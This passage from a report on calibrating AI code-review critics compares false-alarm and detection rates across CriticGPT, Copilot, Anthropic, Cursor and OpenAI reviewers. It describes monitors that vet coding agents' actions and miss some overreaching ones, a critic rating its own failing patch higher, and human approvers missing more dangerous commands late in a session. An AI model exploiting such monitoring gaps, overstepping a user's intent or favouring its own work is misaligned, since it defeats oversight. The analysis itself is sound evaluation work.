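OpenAI reported in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to quote passages from a program and explain what was wrong with them. Most of its training examples were ChatGPT answers into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs.

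CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, although OpenAI's announcement gives 63% as the rate at which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

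Both models also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. McAleese and colleagues controlled this with a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

total = predicted quality + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers did not know which setting was best for training a model on the resulting judgements. Contractors also edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs.

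Another experiment tested how often a critic's alarms were right when faults were rare. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. If 6% was the true share of bad answers, an alarm raised the odds of a real problem about fivefold, compared with ninefold for the neutral wording in the table above and threefold for the fault-seeking wording. The comparison is rough because the critiques may have swayed the people who read them, and the unaided reviewers may have missed real faults.

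### How developers set the balance

Companies that put critics into daily use have mostly chosen fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding models. By October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. They accepted a modest loss of detection because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. In their formula, a finding is worth reporting if this value is positive:

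value = p·S − V − (1 − p)·A

Here p is the chance that the finding is right, S is the loss it prevents, V is the effort of checking it, and A is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose V and A each equal 15 minutes of a developer's time and every alarm contains one finding. Of the three wordings in the table, the approval-seeking one then gives the most value if catching a fault saves less than about 2.8 hours, the neutral one if it saves between about 2.8 and 38 hours, and the fault-seeking one if it saves more than about 38 hours.

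OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses to train coding models, where no developer has to read each alarm. Trębacz and colleagues expect a single critic to do badly at both jobs. They adjust the balance partly by changing the wording of the instructions, which range from reporting only problems that are critical and certain to sharing as many findings as possible.

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes a similar change of aim. In 2024 GitHub wanted reviews to be thorough, but its rule is now that "Silence is better than noise". Copilot now makes no comment in 29% of reviews.

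Other developers divide the work into two steps. In Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and the system then checks their reports to remove false alarms. *Building a better Bugbot* reports that Cursor used to write prompts that restrained its reviewer. Cursor now prompts the reviewer to investigate anything suspicious and relies on tools and validation to maintain quality.

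A second stage can discard real faults too. The blog gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's tests of a system that decides whether a coding agent may carry out an action. Adding a second stage cut false alarms on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but in a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, about 1% of the first stage's alarms would flag harmful actions, compared with 17% of the full system's, which may justify the extra misses.

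OpenAI's equivalent shows how hard it is to measure both errors on the same material. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, and denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached. In the paper's illustrative example of real use, the system denied seven of 720 requests. At the 0.9% denial rate measured on user-approved requests, it would deny six or seven even if users would have approved all 720, so the number of denials is little evidence of how many were right.

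### What the published figures leave out

Most companies report how people react to a critic's findings. Anthropic states that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but an engineer can also ignore a finding without marking it. Cursor measures the share of reported bugs that developers fix before merging the change. In Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, this share rises from 52% in July 2025 to 78%. Zhao treats the remainder as false alarms, although a developer may leave a real but minor bug alone.

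A developer may also act on a bad finding. In Imbue (2026), a model reviewer raised issues with eight of 15 correct solutions to programming tasks. When another model acted on the comments, it broke one of the solutions by changing more than the comment required.

None of these measures counts missed faults. Kwon (2026) points out in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that selecting findings more strictly makes the remaining ones look better, while the report omits the rejected findings.

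Tests with known faults fill part of this gap. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. If 5% of changes were wrong, about 33% of its rejections would be right, the same share as for the neutral critic in the table. However, Opus missed 47% of the faults, while the neutral critic misses 10%. Because Opus rejected only two correct changes, the 33% could plausibly be anything from 13% to 64%.

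Raising Opus's effort from low to medium made it better at telling wrong changes from correct ones, which rewording often fails to do. It caught 11 more wrong changes without rejecting any more correct ones, and its sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.13 to 1.65. However, the stronger tests may have been too strict in 32 of the 55 wrong changes. Without those, the sample was too small to establish that high effort was better than low.

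At low effort, Opus passed 18 changes without any visible thinking, and 12 of them were correct, compared with 21 of the 52 it passed after thinking. Although these quick approvals look like a survey respondent's hurried yes, most of them apparently went to changes that were easy to judge.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared two review prompts on 1,000 public code changes, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The default prompt asked for important findings only, and the other asked for a comprehensive list. The table averages the results for bugs found before and after merging.

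| Model | Bugs in top five findings, default | Bugs in top five findings, comprehensive | Findings per review, default | Findings per review, comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 71% | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 64% | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 63% | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 60% | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The comprehensive prompt helped three of the models catch more known bugs. Within the first ten findings of each review, it added between 19 and 27 findings for each additional known bug. Some of the added findings may be real bugs that nobody had recorded, so the test can measure detection but not the false-alarm rate.

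The balance between catching bugs and cluttering a review depends on more than the model. Here Opus 5 wrote twice as many findings as GPT-5.6 Sol and caught more bugs. In tests by the code-review company CodeRabbit, which used different prompts and software, Sol found 69.7% of known issues, but only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping, while Opus 5 reported little and was usually right.

### A critic's own work

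Developers often test a critic on faults in work by people or other models, then use it to check work by the model it is built on. Its detection rate can fall there, because it may repeat the mistake that produced the fault or favor its own work. Khullar and colleagues found that a model rated a failing patch more highly because it had written the patch itself.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. In tests on known issues, the reviewer caught a smaller share of the issues in model-written code than in human-written code, and its catch rate on model-written code fell faster when it was allowed less reasoning. Authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by the model, compared with 53% for human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues note that the two kinds of code may differ in other ways, and consider the reviewer similarly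 effective on both.

The share of a critic's alarms that are right is a poor measure of leniency towards its own work. Suppose the neutral critic catches only 70% of the flaws in its own outputs, instead of 90%, and accepts 95% of the sound ones. It then misses three times as many flaws, but the share of its alarms that are right rises from 32% to 42%, so a team that tracked only this share would think the critic had improved.

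The source of the test material also matters in other ways. McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ from the errors models make naturally. Yang and colleagues found that reviewers did markedly worse on a large company's private code than on public projects, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the change itself.

### Approval and fault-finding need separate calibration

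A yes-or-no approval question produces one verdict per output, but a request for faults produces a list, which takes a further rule to turn into a verdict. The obvious rule, rejecting any output with a finding, can be far too strict. For example, Anthropic's reviewer reports at least one finding on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines. Shen and colleagues avoided this rule by letting their reviewer pass a change and still record minor concerns.

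The two prompts also need different measurements. A tester needs q1 and q0 for the approval question, but needs the share of known faults that the critic names and the number of false findings per sound output for the request for faults. Someone also has to check that the critic named the actual fault. As with any reworded judge, the tester can't use error rates from one prompt to correct results from the other.

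The tester should measure both sets of rates on material with a realistic share of faults, or recalculate the value of an alarm for that share. The tester should also update the rates when the model changes. The comprehensive prompt that helped Opus 4.8 did little for Opus 5 except make its reviews longer.

### Two wordings, one model

A developer could have the critic judge each output twice, once with an approval-seeking prompt and once with a fault-seeking prompt, and send the output to a person when the verdicts disagree. The next table applies this to the 10,000 outputs in the first example. It assumes that the wording changes only the critic's threshold, so the fault-seeking prompt flags every output that the approval-seeking prompt rejects.

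| Verdicts | Outputs | Flawed outputs | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 490 | 300 | 61% |
| They disagree | 2,835 | 175 | 6% |
| Both accept | 6,675 | 25 | 0.4% |

The pair sorts the work well at the extremes, but the disagreements contain barely more faults than a random sample would. A person would have to read about 16 disagreements to find one fault.

Asking exact opposites, such as "Is it correct?" and "Is it incorrect?", can give a shorter list with a slightly higher share of flawed outputs. At the rates in the earlier audit example, the two answers would conflict on about 794 of the 10,000 outputs, and 72 of those (9%) would be flawed. Another 60 flawed outputs would pass under both wordings.

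Those 60 illustrate the main objection to the method, which is that two prompts to one model share its blind spots. Repeating a review adds little. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 changes again, it gave the same verdict on every one. They also tested three further changes, and all three Claude models accepted each of them at every effort level, although two were wrong by the corrected labels. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both said that it worked. Rewording the question would leave that false evidence in place.

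Using different models may not solve the problem either. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its detection rate by an average of 3.5 points, while combining reviews by three different models raised it by 2.5. Adding human reviewers helped more. They had caught half of the bugs in the collection before merging, and Opus 5 found 64% of the other half, so together they covered 82%. But Opus found 80% of the bugs that people had caught, and its lower rate on the bugs they had missed suggests that people and models tend to miss some of the same ones.

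People also judge less well when they have too many cases to review. In an Anthropic test reported by the website Hyrax, people had to approve or block an agent's commands. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous ones early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who received all 2,835 disagreements might therefore catch few of the 175 faults among them.

An audit with both wordings can measure bias, even though a second wording cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. The audit also takes far less compute than using both wordings on every output. For regular use, a developer can then keep one wording and have people review the critic's most reliable flags, along with a random sample of the outputs it cleared.

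Having a person read a sample of cleared outputs is the only direct check on the critic's blind spots in ordinary work, but it is slow. If 0.4% of cleared outputs are flawed, a person who reads 300 of them should expect to find about one flawed output. Planting known faults gives an estimate much faster, but only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.
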